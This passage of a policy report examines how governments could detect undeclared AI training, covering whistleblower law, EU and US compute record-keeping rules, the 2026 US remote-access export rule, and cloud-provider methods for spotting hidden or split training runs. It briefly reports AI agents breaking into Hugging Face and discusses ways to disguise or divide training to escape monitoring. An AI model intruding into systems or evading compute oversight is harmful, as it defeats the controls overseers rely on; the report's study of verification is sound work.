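Legal protection is the obvious way to raise *p*. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among his methods for finding secret projects, and cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers informants 10–30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would prohibit retaliation, cancel any nondisclosure agreement that would prevent a report, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. It would protect contractors and suppliers as well as employees. It leaves out cash rewards, which its drafters thought governments might see as paying citizens to betray their country.

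Existing protections are narrower. Recital 172 of the EU's AI Act applies the Union's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2025, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. An engineer who helped run an undeclared training job might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would prohibit retaliation against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations of federal law. These laws help most when the hidden work is itself illegal. If no rule requires a developer to declare a training run, an employee who reveals it may have no violation to report.

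A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for staff to know their standing with their employer. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face.

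OpenAI says an internal investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the company's research leaders described a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed, and denied that the decisions had anything to do with raising safety concerns. They said they generally keep employment matters private, and agreed with the researchers that the industry must make sure its models can still be monitored.

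The researchers call the stated reason a pretext. Balesni wrote that he had never shared OpenAI's intellectual property, and that the company told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that Korbak, who had dealt with METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to examine the Hugging Face incident, wrote that talking to METR was his job. In their open letter, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three denied being the source of a press leak about new model designs and said board members and senior executives had known of their outside contacts.

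Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* adds that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages with an outside researcher to disappear. The company suspected a leak about its models' internal design. The three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats later asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers.

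Outsiders cannot tell from the published evidence which account is right. The case also differs from a report to a regulator about illegal work, because it concerned contacts with outside researchers. But the three warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The dismissals could have that effect even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because colleagues who do not know what the three did wrong cannot be sure of avoiding it. In the formula, *p* may have fallen for everyone at the company at once.

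Informants on small teams are easier to identify. If only ten people knew about a project and a regulator suddenly asks about it, the employer has ten suspects. With a roster, the regulator can interview everyone in the department and ask them the same questions, so that the informant does not stand out.

### When AI agents do the research

Headcount and whistleblowing both depend on AI development needing people, which is becoming less true. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to rate the work, so outsiders can't easily check the figure, but the share is clearly rising.

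If AI agents let a company do with 20 people what used to take 200, the chance of a report within a year drops from 87% to 18% at a *p* of 1%. The smaller team would also look normal in a personnel record, because every developer's teams would be shrinking. Scher expects that once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project will need only compute. There would then be no specialists to track, and the physical evidence would be the chips.

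Adding agents to the roster would not restore the signal. A developer can start and stop copies of an agent at will, so the number of agents on a given day is a poor measure of a project's size. A compute log that links jobs to agents would be a better way to trace their work. Agents might also take over part of the whistleblower's role. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers agreements under which developers train their models to refuse to help violate a treaty, and inspectors rerun part of the training to check. A group working in secret could train its own model without that refusal, so the idea would mainly restrain developers who rent or license someone else's model. Monitoring agents does raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

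### Objections to a staff register

Governments could use a register of AI researchers for purposes other than safety. Scher warns that they could misuse verification measures for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. The risk varies greatly between measures. His catalog includes both a protected channel for whistleblowers, which intrudes on almost nobody, and monitoring software on researchers' devices, which intrudes on everyone who has to use it. A roster of the people working on a project above a compute threshold falls between the two, since it stops covering people when they leave the project. Monitoring the employment of named individuals continues after they leave, which makes it much harder to justify outside an international ban.

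Some researchers might avoid a field in which the state keeps a list of them, which is partly the aim of the draft treaty. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. A licensing scheme has no such aim, so discouraging lawful work would simply be a drawback. Limiting the record-keeping requirement to large projects would spare most academics, but it would also leave out the small groups that are hardest for the regulator to detect.

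Privacy is the easiest objection to partly address. The record needs roles and dates, not home addresses or private messages, and data-protection law would limit how long a regulator could keep it. The company could also keep the roster and show it to inspectors on request. Scher thinks companies would accept providing records on request more readily than hosting resident auditors, but that the records would provide weaker evidence.

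Companies may also fear that a leaked roster would help rivals poach their staff, but the Thinking Machines departures suggest that rivals already know who the leading researchers are, and many model papers include long lists of contributors. The access rights are more sensitive, because a list of the people who can copy a company's best model would be valuable to a thief or a foreign intelligence service. A regulator that collected such lists from every developer would also become a target. That is a good reason to keep the access field on the company's premises, even if the rest of the roster goes to the regulator.

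## What must developers, cloud providers and data centers record under current law?

No law in the European Union or the United States appears to require a developer to log every job its chips run or keep a roster of its staff, but some laws require parts of such records. In the EU, a developer must record how much compute went into each general-purpose model it puts on the market. Under a US rule that took effect in November 2026, a company selling AI chips to a foreign data center must find out who that center's customers are. US state laws mostly concern safety plans and incident reports, which contain little about compute.

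### The European Union: a file for each model

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they trained them. General-purpose models are those that can do a wide range of tasks. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text.

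That company must keep technical documentation. An annex to the Act lists what it must contain, including the compute used for training, the training time, and the known or estimated energy use. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model falls into the Act's stricter class of "models with systemic risk".

The Act presumes that a model belongs to the stricter class once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or the developer learning that it will. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate the total before the main training run starts, so a notification can arrive before the model exists. Estimates must be within 30% of the true figure, which is about as accurate as the two counting methods can be. A developer may argue that its model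 is harmless despite its size, but it must still notify the Commission.

A voluntary code of practice, also from July 2025, includes a standard form for the documentation. The form has entries for the number of parameters, the size of the training data, the training compute and the training time. Developers give the training time in both calendar days and "hardware days", one chip working for one day. DeepSeek-V3's main run, for example, would come to 111,000 hardware days. These entries are enough for the consistency check between parameters, tokens and chip-hours, although every figure comes from the developer. Companies that sign the code keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model reaches the market. Meta declined to sign, so it has the same duty to document but can choose its own format.

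The company keeps the completed form until the AI Office (the Commission's unit for such models) or a national authority requests it. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market in August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

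This system counts compute per model, so a developer gains nothing by spreading a training run over several sites. But the form doesn't list staff, and because it doesn't list sites either, it could not show that any of the work happened outside a licensed facility. A bigger gap is that a developer may have no file to keep if it trains a model only for research or certain internal uses and never puts it on the market. The Act also excludes models for military use altogether. Most small groups that adapt an existing model are not covered either, because under the guidelines they take on a model developer's duties only if the adaptation used more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

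The Act does not require cloud companies to count what their customers train. EU energy law does require operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their floor area, power capacity and energy consumption to a European database every year. At about 10 kilowatts per eight-chip machine, 500 kilowatts would run about 400 H100s. The reports include nothing about chips or customers, and a bank's data center files the same figures as an AI company's. The database would still give an AI regulator an initial list of sites, including much smaller ones than any AI law covers.

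### Federal reporting rules that lapsed

The United States briefly required reports on both training runs and the places where they could happen. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, imposed this requirement under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Companies developing or planning a model that would take more than 10²⁶ operations to train had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection against theft, who held the trained parameters, and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

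The order also required anyone who acquired or held a very large cluster to report its location and total computing power. A cluster qualified if its machines were in one data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100 chips running at their 16-bit peak.

Under these two thresholds, a cluster too small to report could still have completed a reportable training run. A cluster of 50,000 H100s would have been half the reportable size, but at 40% of peak speed it could have finished a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. Its owner would have had nothing to report, so the government would have depended on the developer to declare the run. Two such clusters in different cities would also have been exempt, even if a developer had joined them for a single run, because the order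 counted only machines in the same data center.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make reporting under the order routine. Companies would have reported every quarter on their current activities and their plans for the next six months, and would have had 30 days to answer follow-up questions. The department expected no more than fifteen companies to exceed the thresholds at first. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the department never finalized the rule.

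A January 2024 proposal, also never made final, would have imposed a know-your-customer rule on cloud companies to counter foreign hackers. US providers, and foreign firms reselling their services, would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and their ultimate owners. The provider would have recorded each such customer's name, address, means of payment and the IP addresses it connected from, and kept these records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. The provider would also have had to tell Commerce if a foreign customer's work could produce a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. It would not have had to report a US company for training a model without declaring it.

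### State laws

California came close to requiring more in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have made operators of large computing clusters keep records on any customer renting enough compute to train a covered model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Operators would have had to establish the customer's identity, payment method and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. For repeat customers, they would also have had to log the time and IP address of each access. Operators would have had to keep the records for seven years, and the state's attorney general could have requested them.

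Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He was objecting to the bill's threshold more than to its record-keeping requirements, but the veto blocked those requirements too.

The law California did pass, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, drops the duties on cluster operators. It has been in force since January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A developer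 needs to know its compute total to tell whether the law applies, but it is not required to publish the figure. If a company blacks out part of a published document, it must keep the full version for five years.

One provision does concern unreleased models. It requires the largest developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The state could learn from these summaries that a powerful unreleased model exists, if the developer files honestly.

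New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, resembles California's law but also requires large developers to register with the state. A register makes it easier to notice a missing company, although companies with little revenue would not have to register. Illinois has also legislated on frontier developers. None of these state laws appears to require a compute log or a list of the people working on a model.

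### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The most demanding duties toward customers now in force come from US export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security already restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could often rent time on the chips in a third country. The bureau had advised in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

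The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, on November 19, 2026, while the public could still comment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the comment period ends on January 19, 2027. The rule requires a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data center if the sender knows that the center gives certain companies access to a large amount of computing power. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

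A "large amount" means more than 12 million in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the bureau's measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the definition:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-and-add operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

Doubling gives the usual count of operations, which is 989.5 trillion a second for an H100 at 16 bits, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. The result is the same in 8-bit arithmetic, because the chip is twice as fast and the numbers are half as long. TPP therefore avoids the ambiguity over number formats that makes FLOP estimates from chip-hours so uncertain. Crossing the threshold of 12 million takes 758 H100s (95 servers with eight chips each) or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

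This threshold is low compared with earlier ones. In 16-bit arithmetic it equals 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, less than a hundredth of the cluster size in Biden's order. It is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that a customer could have bought each year without a license under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The government never enforced that export rule and has now formally rescinded it. The 95 servers would draw roughly a megawatt, while the bureau told exporters in May 2025 to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts.

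**Linked data centers.** The rule adds up capacity across linked data centers as well as within each one. It defines them as facilities networked so that they can "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole", as quoted by Legal 500. A digital link is enough, so the sites can be far apart. If an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Thailand and another 400 in Brazil, and runs the two sites as one system, the total is 12.7 million TPP and the rule applies.

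No other measure described here treats separate sites in this way, but it is unclear how far the definition extends. If a customer rents 400 chips from each of two unrelated companies and joins them with its own software, neither operator runs a linked facility in any ordinary sense, and the two may not know about each other. The chip seller's duty depends on what it knows, and knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, but a seller supplying only one of the two centers would have little reason for suspicion. Structuring, which means dividing a job to keep each part below a threshold, therefore looks easier across operators than within one.

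It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to all covered customers combined or to each customer group separately. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the bureau as counting the access that covered companies receive at a center, which suggests a combined total. Katten advises operators to track compute for each customer group. Two unrelated Chinese companies with 400 chips each would put a center over the threshold only on the first reading. An operator needs much the same records either way, because it can't add up its covered customers' access without identifying them.

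**Customer records.** In addition to knowing its own customer, a chip seller must now obtain information about the data center's know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to the bureau. The checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the center's customers. They must also look beyond the customer named in the contract. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule covers a center whose customer comes from an unrestricted country but trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

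Suppose a supplier is about to send 1,000 H100s to a data center in Poland, which plans to rent 800 of them to a startup in Singapore. The supplier asks for the center's customer checks, which show that the startup has Singaporean owners but is training a model for a company in Shanghai. Eight hundred H100s amount to 12.7 million TPP, so the supplier needs a license before shipping.

If the center refuses to answer, or can't, the rule treats that as a red flag and presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier then has to resolve the doubt or get a license. This is probably the rule's most useful feature for anyone designing a record-keeping duty. An ordinary filing requirement depends on the regulator noticing that a filing is missing. Here the missing information stops a sale, so the supplier has its own reason to press the center for answers. The presumption doesn't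 address false answers, and it puts less pressure on a center that already has all the chips it needs.

The rule tries to deal with that last case by also covering later changes. If a center starts serving a covered company above the threshold after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator needs authorization, even if it took no part in the original import. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers that ship without a license must tell recipients about this condition. Centers that were already providing such access when the bureau published the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't specify exactly which prohibition such a license would lift, and questions whether the bureau has statutory authority for the whole rule.

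The one use-based exemption from the license requirement is for compute that serves only a commercial recommender system, such as the software that ranks products in an online shop. To claim it, the supplier must file with the government the customer's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks it made.

An earlier rule, from January 2026, used customer checks in a similar way for chips going to China itself. Exporters seeking case-by-case review of certain sales must show that the recipient will screen for unauthorized remote users (Federal Register, 2026).

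**Monthly reports.** Separately from the 12 million threshold, the November rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Recipients with a US headquarters or US parent are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments. Reports are due by the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review (2026), they cover the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

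These reports are close to the chip registry that Sastry and colleagues discussed, but they cover only five countries and one group of buyers. Other shipments to those countries also appear in license applications. A regulator could compare the deliveries with the clusters that companies have declared. This would show where the chips went, but not how they were used afterward.

The rule requires a data center to know how much capacity each covered customer can use and who owns that customer. It doesn't require the data center to log jobs, chip-hours or training runs, or anyone to record who works on a model. Companies hold the customer records and give them to the bureau only on request. The general retention period under the export regulations is five years.

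The November rule's largest omission is US territory. Chips in a US data center have not left the country, so the rule by its terms doesn't cover compute rented there, as National Law Review notes. A Chinese company's subsidiary could rent 5,000 H100s in Texas without triggering the new data-center control. The unfinished 2024 proposal on cloud customers would have produced at least a record of the subsidiary's identity. The November rule also doesn't restrict a US or European developer that rents chips abroad for work it should have declared at home. The developer would appear in the data center's customer file, but only as an ordinary customer.

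### What 758 chips can train

The 12 million figure limits the computing power available at any moment, whereas the EU and California thresholds apply to the total work done. The hardware method for counting training compute calculates that total from computing power and running time.

At 40% of peak, a fairly good utilization, 758 H100s perform 758 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4, or about 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. They would take nearly 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶. At 30% utilization, these times rise to 17 months and 14 years.

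So a company that stays just under the US limit at a single center can't train a frontier model there in any useful time. But it could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about four months, or train a specialized model needing 10²³ FLOP in four days. The limit applies separately to each center or linked group, so the company could have the same capacity at each of ten unlinked centers. With software that used them together without losing speed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 39 days.

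A capacity threshold can flag undeclared development earlier than a threshold on total FLOP, because the data center knows how many chips a customer has rented before any work begins. The FLOP total emerges only as the run proceeds, and it depends on how well the customer's software uses the chips. But a capacity threshold also catches many companies that rent 758 chips only to answer users' requests. How well a provider can distinguish them from developers using its own data is a separate question.

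### Malaysia's planned disclosures

Malaysia, one of the five countries that now need a license, also plans to collect its own records. In November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that a law would require data centers to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of AI chips they import. The government was still considering the plan when Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported it. The Digital Ministry is drafting a data-center bill and expects to bring it to parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

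It is sensible to collect records of both electricity use and chip imports because each can be checked against the other. Suppose a center declares 10,000 imported H100s. At roughly 1.25 kilowatts each, counting the rest of the server, they would need about 12.5 megawatts. If the center's total consumption averages 5 megawatts, most of the chips are idle, waiting for installation, or somewhere else. The power company can confirm the electricity use, and the chip seller can confirm the number of chips.

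Johari later narrowed the plan, saying that centers would have to declare only chips subject to US export controls. A center full of Chinese-made AI chips would then declare its power use but no chips, so it would look like a large data center with ordinary servers. The restriction suits the aim of satisfying the US government much better than the aim of knowing where AI development happens.

The ministry had no details about operators' Chinese customers when Johari answered questions in late November. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told a Malaysian newspaper that this was understandable because nobody had required operators to disclose such information and most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. He also said, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), that colocation operators, which rent out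 space and power to companies that bring their own machines, may know little about who uses the computing power. The US rule makes chip sellers responsible for getting this information from data centers, some of which do not have it.

### Bills and registry proposals

Two bills in the US Congress would go further than any of these laws, but neither is in force. One is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), from Sanders and Casar. If it gave a federal agency the full access to data centers that Wilkins described, inspectors could read a company's own job logs instead of waiting for a summary, but only at data centers the agency knew about.

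The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up an evaluation program at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to give the department code, training data, trained parameters and details of the training on request, and could not deploy a model without taking part. Violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The department could use the code and data to recalculate a model's training compute itself, but the bill would not help it find a model whose developer never came forward.

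In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a more modest measure for the United States, a national registry in which developers would register large models with the government and confidentially disclose how they built them. The EU already has a somewhat similar system for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, since developers must notify the Commission and the Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models.

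A registry contains only what developers enter in it, but it becomes more useful if someone else has to check it. For instance, if the law forbade cloud companies to host unregistered models above the threshold, a developer that had skipped registration would have trouble selling access, much as a data center that refuses to identify its customers now has trouble buying US chips. This rule would take effect only after training, and it would not affect a developer that kept its model to itself. A registry of planned training runs that providers had to check before renting out a large cluster would take effect before training, but no law now in force in the EU or the United States appears to include one.

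The table compares the main measures. None of them requires a list of the people who work on a model.

| Measure and status | Who keeps or files the record | What it contains | Who sees it | Kept for | Work at several sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice (in force) | Developers that market general-purpose models in the EU | Training compute, training time, energy; notification above 10²⁵ FLOP | AI Office and national authorities, on request; Commission, for notifications | 10 years under the code | Included in the model's total, without a list of sites |
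| EU energy reporting (in force) | Data centers of 500 kilowatts or more | Floor area, power capacity, energy use | European database | Filed yearly | Each site files separately |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) and 2024 reporting rule (never final) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; owners of clusters above 10²⁰ a second | Training plans, security, test results; cluster location and power | Commerce Department | Not in force | The order's cluster test covered single data centers |
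| US cloud customer rule (proposed 2024) | US cloud companies and foreign resellers | Identity, owners, payment and internet addresses of foreign customers | Provider; Commerce, for some training runs | 2 years after last use or closure | Each provider sees its own part |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Operators of large clusters | Customer identity and purpose; access times | Attorney general, on request | 7 years | Each operator sees its own part |
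| California's 2025 frontier law (in force) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Model and incident reports; risk plans from the largest | Public; Office of Emergency Services | 5 years for unredacted versions | Included in the model's total |
| New York RAISE Act (due January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Registration, safety plans, incidents | State; public in part | Varies by document | Included in the model's total |
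| US remote-access rule (in force) | Chip sellers and foreign data centers | Customer ownership, capacity above 12 million TPP, monthly shipments to five countries | Bureau of Industry and Security | 5 years | Added up across linked data centers |
| Malaysian disclosure law (planned) | Data centers | Electricity use; imports of US-controlled chips | Government | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |

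## What can a cloud provider's records reveal about a customer's training runs?

A cloud company has to know which customer is using which chips and for how long. Assigning servers, billing for them by the second or the month, watching for faults and fraud, and answering legal requests all leave records. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers in late 2023 and early 2024 and found that they often also collect technical readings from their servers to improve the service. A regulator interested in training on rented chips could therefore start with existing data.

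### What the provider can see

The table lists the main records, following Heim and colleagues' survey. A provider can keep all of them without reading the customer's code or data.

| Record | What it indicates | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses, login times | Who the customer is and where it connects from | Yes, much of it |
| Chips assigned and hours of use | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
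| Power draw | How hard the machines worked | Yes, at a substantial cost in efficiency |
| Traffic between servers | Which servers shared a job, and whether the pattern resembles training | Yes, possibly at a substantial cost |
| Traffic into and out of the cluster | Whether outside machines took part, or users were sending requests | Yes, for example by adding traffic |
| Activity of chip cores and memory | Steady for training, usually variable for serving users | Yes, possibly at a substantial cost |
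| Operations counted by number format | Whether the work was AI or scientific computing, and how much there was | Yes, possibly at a moderate cost |

The most reliable record, of how many chips a customer rented and for how long, is also the least specific. A customer that rents 4,000 H100s for two months would get the same invoice whether it trained one large model, trained ten smaller ones or answered users' requests. The technical readings help to distinguish these uses, but a provider can't always get them. When a customer rents "bare metal" servers, on which it controls all the software, the provider has trouble reading the chips' activity, although it still runs the network.

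Providers normally don't look at a customer's code, training data or settings, and their contracts generally forbid it except to repair the service or comply with the law. A provider therefore can't calculate a training run's compute from the model's parameters and training tokens. It also can't tell whether the training data included biological sequences, or whether the customer tested the model for dangerous abilities. Some newer chips, including the H100, have a protected mode that could let a customer prove such facts without exposing anything else. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had fully validated this in commercial use.

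### From sign-up to report

Heim and colleagues want providers to act as intermediaries between AI developers and the government. They compare providers to airlines, which must keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some people. A provider would protect its customers' models from theft, keep records of compute use, check what customers say about their work, and restrict access for those who break the rules.

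The identity checks come from an earlier proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), which asked the US government to require them for customers using large amounts of compute. Egan and Heim saw the cloud as easier to control than chip exports because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers because those customers might build their own capacity or rent elsewhere. The November 2026 rule on remote access requires customer checks at some foreign data centers, but no US law has adopted the wider scheme.

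Suppose providers had to report any customer whose training passed 10²⁵ FLOP, and a company asked one of them for 20,000 H100s for three months. Taken together, the two proposals would work roughly like this:

1. **Sign-up.** The provider carries out the know-your-customer check. For a customer this large, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the banks' "enhanced due diligence", which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. Egan and Heim add that the check should confirm that the customer is a legal entity, in case an AI system tries to rent compute for itself.
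2. **Declaration.** The provider has already listed which of its hardware configurations could efficiently train a frontier model. Because the request is on that list, the company must state what it will use the chips for. If it declares a large training run, the provider could ask for proof that it has notified the government.
3. **Metering.** The provider converts chip-hours into FLOP as they accumulate. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes Egan and Heim's scheme as setting warnings at fixed fractions of the threshold. At 40% of peak speed, this customer would reach half the threshold in about a week and all of it in about 15 days.
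4. **Checking.** Software compares the technical readings with those from jobs of a known type. If the company declared that it was serving users but the readings resemble training, the provider investigates and asks for an explanation.
5. **Reporting.** Egan and Heim would have the provider report customers that match high-risk profiles set by the government. Heim and colleagues suggest reporting when the provider has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, so that the government doesn't receive every reading. The provider could also limit or suspend the customer's access if the law authorized it.

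Heim and colleagues warn that if a developer owns its data centers or is closely tied to its cloud company, both sides have an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports. They suggest outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme for these cases.

### Recognizing training from the outside

Calculating how much compute a customer used is mostly arithmetic, but checking what the customer says it ran is harder. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI jobs across ten model designs, using a public MIT dataset with readings from more than 3,000 jobs. Much of this research uses jobs that the researchers ran themselves on a few types of hardware. A commercial cloud would be more varied, and its customers might have reasons to disguise their work.

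Even 95% accuracy might not be good enough. Suppose customers declare 2,000 large jobs a year as something other than training, and ten of those declarations are false. A classifier that is right 95% of the time for both kinds of job would flag nine or ten of the hidden training runs, along with about 100 jobs that customers had declared truthfully.

A more recent method looks for signs of training in electricity use. In conventional large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, so their power draw has a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for that rhythm in meter readings taken at least twice a second. On simulated data, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. Only one of the eight disguises they tried was effective. In its strongest form, it hid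 training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87% of such runs at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. In small-scale tests, that disguise also required 93–267% more compute to train a model to the same standard.

If the full-day figures held for the 2,000 jobs, the method would catch eight or nine hidden runs and raise about two false alarms, down from 100. But real data centers may be messier than simulated ones. The method also measures power for a whole facility, so a building shared by many customers would probably need a separate meter for each large cluster.

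### Dividing a run

A developer that can't disguise its training might instead split a run so that each record is too small to report, a practice known in banking as structuring. It could split the run over time, with each job continuing from the partly trained model the last one produced. It could also run the parts simultaneously under several accounts or at several companies, with the parts exchanging updates.

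Heim and colleagues think a well-chosen threshold would make it difficult to hide a training run by splitting it among providers. They argue that each new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold is just above today's largest runs, a developer of the next generation would need more than ten providers to keep each share below it, and few companies have enough chips. This works for a developer aiming far above the threshold, but one that needs only 1.6 times the threshold can manage with two providers.

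Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to detect divided runs from providers' records. Their method rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host a frontier training run.
- These companies record the hardware, duration, network traffic and energy use of each job.
- They verify who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to each other or to a central body.
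- The developer wants its model within about 18 months.

The second assumption is already largely true. The fourth is only partly true so far, and detection across companies depends on it.

The method first sorts individual jobs. A job counts as training if the customer declares it as training. Otherwise, the software compares the job's total operations, its operations per second and the speed of the links between its servers with a limit for each. A job above all three limits counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as potential training. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴ for a single job, so that the method still picks out smaller pieces of a larger run.

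The software then examines all of a customer's suspect jobs together. It adds up the compute used by jobs that ran one after another, jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data, and combinations of the two. If any sum exceeds the legal threshold, or the customer's combined operations per second exceed a set rate, the customer goes on a list for inspection.

Seferis and Fist would set the rate limit low enough that nobody below it could train a frontier model in less than three or four years, by which time the field would have advanced. A run of 10²⁶ operations over three years averages about 1.06 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or roughly 2,700 H100s at 40% of peak. A customer with more chips than that would be flagged even if it split the work into shorter jobs, because splitting doesn't lower the rate.

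Jobs that run simultaneously leave a different trace, which is the data passing between them. If a model has 650 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, and training updates them 100,000 times, sending the full set after every update would mean 130,000 terabytes of traffic. Seferis and Fist cite small experiments, on models of up to a billion parameters, that reduced such traffic about 500-fold. The same reduction here would leave 260 terabytes, or about 0.4 gigabits a second over two months. A busy website could send as much, so the volume alone is weak evidence of training. Seferis and Fist rely more on the pattern of traffic, because the exchanges are regular and a training run normally needs little communication with the outside world.

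Adding fake activity to disguise a training run can only increase the compute it uses, so the run would still exceed the limits. That is a good reason to flag the job, but the same limits also flag a company that uses 5,000 chips to serve customers, and someone then has to tell the two apart. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) argues that the defense against structuring (splitting a run across providers to stay under the limits) fails if customers can disguise training well enough to fool each provider.

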